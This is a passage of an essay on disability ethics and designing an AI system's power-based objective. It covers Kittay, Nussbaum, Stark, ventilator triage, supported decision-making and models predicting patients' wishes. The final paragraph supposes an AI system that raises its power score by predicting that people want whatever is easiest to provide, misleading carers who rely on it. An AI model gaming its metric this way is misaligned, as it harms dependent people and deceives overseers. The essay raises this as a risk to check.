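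Nussbaum has discussed Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha has severe intellectual disability and cerebral palsy, cannot speak, and depends on others for all her daily care. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes her as sociable and affectionate, and says she loves music and playing in water. Kittay welcomes much of Nussbaum's list of capabilities but objects to using it to define a life with human dignity, because it includes practical reasoning and political participation, which Sesha will probably never be capable of. Kittay argues that any such norm will exclude someone. She also rejects Nussbaum's description of Sesha's life as tragic, saying that Sesha has a very good life without those abilities.

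Kittay bases dignity on relationships of care instead. Everyone who survives infancy has depended on someone's care, so everyone is "some mother's child", whatever their abilities. This account includes Sesha without requiring her to reason or vote. But Kittay accepts that an abandoned infant whom nobody in the community would have cared for does not yet have equal dignity in her strong sense. The gap is small, but such an infant badly needs protection.

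In *Respecting Human Dignity*, Stark (2009) criticises how Nussbaum justifies her list. Nussbaum draws it from ideas about human dignity and from what people want after informed discussion, then argues that people with very different beliefs could all endorse it. Stark objects that if the ability to reason is part of human dignity, a state must show people who can reason that they have reason to accept its principles. A social contract, based on what people would agree to under fair conditions, is designed to do this.

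Stark adds that people with the most severe cognitive impairments could not take part in Nussbaum's consensus either. Others could accept the list on their behalf, but Nussbaum had rejected a similar role for trustees in contract theories. She thought relying on trustees would make dependent people's interests matter only because someone else cared about them.

Stark is right that in both theories some people choose principles for others, and anyone who designs an AI system's objective does the same. But this does not make the theories equally good, because a principle that other people choose can still give someone a claim in their own right, as Nussbaum's list does.

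### The bottomless pit

A society that must bring everyone up to a threshold may have to spend without limit on someone who will never reach it. Philosophers call this the bottomless-pit problem. Arrow gives the example of expensive medical procedures. Capability theories seem especially vulnerable to the problem because they measure what people can do rather than what they receive. Nussbaum also forbids trade-offs between capabilities, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

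One reply is that other people have thresholds too, so a society that spent everything on one person would leave others without the minimum they are owed. Counting everyone's thresholds prevents the worst results, but anything left after others reach theirs could still go to someone who gains almost nothing from it, as with the 3-bit cutoff in the six-unit example. The system could instead maximise the number of people who reach the threshold. A would then get nothing, even if help could take A from 0 bits to 2.9.

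Asking to bring people "as close as possible" leaves the same question open. Taken literally, it would justify any sacrifice for any improvement. If it means as close as is reasonable, someone has to decide how much a small improvement is worth compared with other people's gains.

Theories based on need have a similar difficulty. The health economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff proposed in 1993 that a person's need for health care is the amount required to use up their capacity to benefit. A patient whom no treatment can help therefore needs none, but a patient who would keep gaining a tiny amount from each further treatment could need an enormous amount. Like leximin, the definition works when the gain is exactly zero and fails when it is just above zero.

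Stark limits the cost by dividing the social contract into two stages. In the first, people who know they can all cooperate choose principles for sharing what they produce, including the difference principle. In the second, they write a constitution without knowing whether they will be too disabled to cooperate, so they would guarantee the most generous minimum income or level of provision possible. The difference principle sets the limit, because taxes cannot rise beyond the point where the least advantaged people who cooperate would start to lose.

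This prevents any one person's needs from using up everyone else's share. It also makes provision for severely disabled people depend on how much the economy produces under rules chosen without them. Stark replies that if too little remained for adequate care, people might have to revise the first set of principles. Her minimum covers needs such as food, clothing, shelter and transport, but she leaves aside the distribution of health care, where the hardest cases arise.

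### Excluding people from an AI system's objective

An AI system could copy Rawls's simplification by leaving out people whose power it can't raise, or can raise only slightly. The table gives the final scores of A, B, C and D in the same six-unit example.

| A's gain per unit | Leximin with A included | Leximin with A excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 5, 5, 5) | (0, 5, 5, 5) |
| 0.001 bits | (0.006, 1, 3, 5) | (0, 5, 5, 5) |
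| 1 bit | (3.33, 3.33, 3.33, 5) | (0, 5, 5, 5) |

Exclusion gives a sensible result in the first two rows. It also makes maximin usable again, because the lowest score is now B's, which the system can raise. In the third row, the system excludes A by mistake, so A gets nothing instead of 3.33 bits, while B and C each get 1.67 bits more than they otherwise would.

The first row is the same in both columns because leximin already ignores people whose scores are fixed. Under leximin, therefore, excluding someone makes a difference only if that person could gain or lose from the system's choice, which is a strong reason to be suspicious of exclusion.

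The possible losses are worse than the missed gains. Suppose A has a music switch worth 1 bit of power, and nothing could give A more. If the objective excludes A, the system could take the switch away to give someone else a hundredth of a bit. People with so little power are often the least able to resist or complain, and they depend on others for almost everything.

Excluding people whose power can't be raised also requires the system to identify them. Suppose that 10 people in a population of 10,000 can't gain any power, and a classifier identifies all of them but also wrongly selects 1% of the rest. The system would exclude about 110 people, including about 100 it could have helped. Testing only people with low scores would avoid many of these mistakes, but those are the people whose abilities are hardest to measure.

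American states faced a similar choice in 2020, when they feared a shortage of ventilators. Alabama's 2010 plan allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. Disability groups complained to the Office for Civil Rights, part of the federal health department. In April 2020 the office announced that Alabama had withdrawn the criteria. The office had already warned hospitals not to ration care according to stereotypes or judgments about a disabled person's quality of life.

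Triage plans are supposed to direct scarce treatment to people who can benefit from it. A person with a profound intellectual disability and pneumonia may benefit from a ventilator as much as anyone else, so Alabama's categories did not serve that purpose. A designer who intended to exclude only people who cannot gain power could make the same mistake by using a diagnosis to identify them.

Assessing each patient individually is better but does not remove the problem. Many hospitals use a score for organ failure that includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, a test of consciousness. The scale gives a lower mark to someone who can't speak intelligibly, even if they have never been able to speak. In their revised plans, states therefore told hospitals to adjust for existing disabilities. The disputes show that officials can write a broad exclusion into an emergency rule and leave it there for ten years.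 They were mainly about written plans, so we can't tell from them how many patients hospitals would have turned away.

### Protecting people who are left out of the ranking

Tennessee's revised plan, also from 2020, included a more limited protection. If someone who used a ventilator every day brought it to hospital, staff could not give it to another patient. The rule did not give that person priority for new equipment.

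An AI system could similarly rule out any option that makes an excluded person worse off, then rank the rest by everyone else's power. A would keep the music switch, but a tiny possible gain to A would no longer outweigh large gains to others.

A strict version would be too sensitive to small losses. In the earlier example of a noisy ward, it would prevent the system from helping anyone. The rule could allow small losses, as long as it limited their total over time.

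A more serious problem is that a person with 0 bits may have no power left to lose, so a rule that protected only their power would allow the system to neglect them or even let them die. The protections have to cover other things too, such as life, food, relief from pain, company and privacy.

Kittay writes that when Sesha was 32, a carer wheeled her, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom through a corridor where other residents and staff might see her. The director of the agency that ran the home thought this offended Sesha's dignity and had another room converted to give her more privacy. Kittay was not sure that Sesha had minded. Converting the room may not have increased Sesha's power, but it was still a reasonable thing to do for her.

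Protecting people against loss also gives the system no reason to look for improvements. Someone who had never had a switch would lose nothing, but would never get one. The objective would need to give some weight to that person's possible gains, or set aside a budget for finding them. A designer who gave those gains a limited weight from the start would have much less reason to exclude anyone.

### Control over parts of a life

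Someone may score low because a system measures the wrong abilities. In *Capabilities for All?*, Begon (2017) argues that Nussbaum's theory makes this mistake by defining capabilities as opportunities to function in particular ways. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, for example, which some asexual people can't experience and don't want. Some autistic people can't form relationships in the way the list describes, but consider their lives complete. It would be insulting to offer them a cure on the grounds that a dignified life requires such functioning.

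Begon would instead give people control over important areas of life, such as health, relationships and sensory experience. A deaf person could choose a cochlear implant, but also education in sign language, interpreters and visible traffic signals. The state would support a range of options without assuming that hearing is best.

Such areas could also guide the choice of goals in a power score, and people with different disabilities could help decide which areas matter.

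Begon says that few impairments leave someone with only one option in an area of life. This is convincing for her examples of asexuality, autism, deafness and blindness, but less convincing for a person in a permanent coma, who may have no control in any area. Changing the list of goals does not help such a person.

### Whose power a guardian exercises

Most people exercise much of their power through others, as when someone orders a meal and a cook makes it. Kittay imagines a woman with quadriplegia whose carer carries out the woman's decisions and makes none herself. The power is the woman's, since the result would be different if she decided differently.

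The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers extended this idea in the 2000s to people who need help with thinking. They compared a trustee to a prosthetic limb, which does part of what a missing limb would do without replacing the person who uses it. A supporter might notice what someone enjoys, suggest a plan that fits, and revise it based on how the person reacts. The resulting idea of a good life can belong to the person even if they could not have formed it alone.

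Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires states to provide the support disabled people need to use that capacity. Unlike an artificial leg, a supporter has opinions and interests, so the article also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

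In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention went further and called on states to replace guardians who decide for people with arrangements that support people's own decisions. It said that if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, supporters should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their own view of the person's best interests. Some governments disagree. Canada, for example, reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

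A power-based objective needs to distinguish these arrangements. Suppose a parent can choose among a thousand ways to spend the day with a newborn. If the system counted the parent's options as the baby's, the baby would have about 10 bits of power and would no longer be at the floor, but would have no more influence than before. The system could also satisfy its duty to the baby by giving the parent more options, and it would count the same power twice.

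A better test is whether the outcome would change if the person wanted something different. Sesha has some control over the music if a carer turns it off when Sesha looks unhappy and leaves it on when she smiles, but none if the carer plays whatever the carer likes. When the director moved Sesha to another room, she was guessing what Sesha would want or acting on her own view of dignity, so the decision was the director's, though it may have been right.

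In Nussbaum's example of voting, if a surrogate votes on behalf of someone who can't make any choice, the vote does not express that person's power under this test. It may still be justified as representing the person's interests or recognising their equal status. A system should record it as representation, because calling it power would suggest that the person has control they lack.

### Models of what a patient would want

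Surrogates often guess wrong about what patients want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in various situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a statistical tool that would predict an incapacitated patient's preferences from those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, other writing and past medical decisions. They argued that this was feasible and ethically desirable, but did not test it on patients.

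More accurate predictions would not always give patients more power. Suppose 80% of patients would want a certain treatment, and a model recommends it for everyone. The model is right 80% of the time, but no patient's wishes affect the result. Another model is right 75% of the time, both for patients who would want the treatment and for those who wouldn't, so it gives each patient some control. If treatment and no treatment are the only outcomes counted, Heitzig and Potham's 2025 score gives a patient 0 bits of power under the first model and about 0.17 bits under the second.

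If a human surrogate were right 68% of the time whichever option the patient preferred, the same score would oddly give the patient −0.11 bits, slightly less than if everyone got the same treatment. The score penalizes unreliability here just as it did for the person with two buttons. Channel capacity would instead give the patient about 0.1 bits. Researchers testing these models should therefore report separately how often each model is right about patients who want treatment and about those who do not.

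It also matters when the patient formed the preferences. A model trained on someone's past writing may extend the influence they had before losing consciousness, much as a written instruction does. This could help a dying person whose earlier wishes were clear, though people sometimes change their minds once they are ill. For an infant, or an adult who has never used language, a model could instead use videos of what they enjoy or reports from their carers. If it relied only on records from other patients, it would be following those patients' preferences.

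A system that both predicts what someone wants and measures that person's power could raise the power score by predicting that they want whatever is easiest to provide. The person may be unable to correct the prediction, and a carer who relies on the system may come to believe it. Someone who is independent of the system and spends time with the person should therefore check its predictions against how the person responds.
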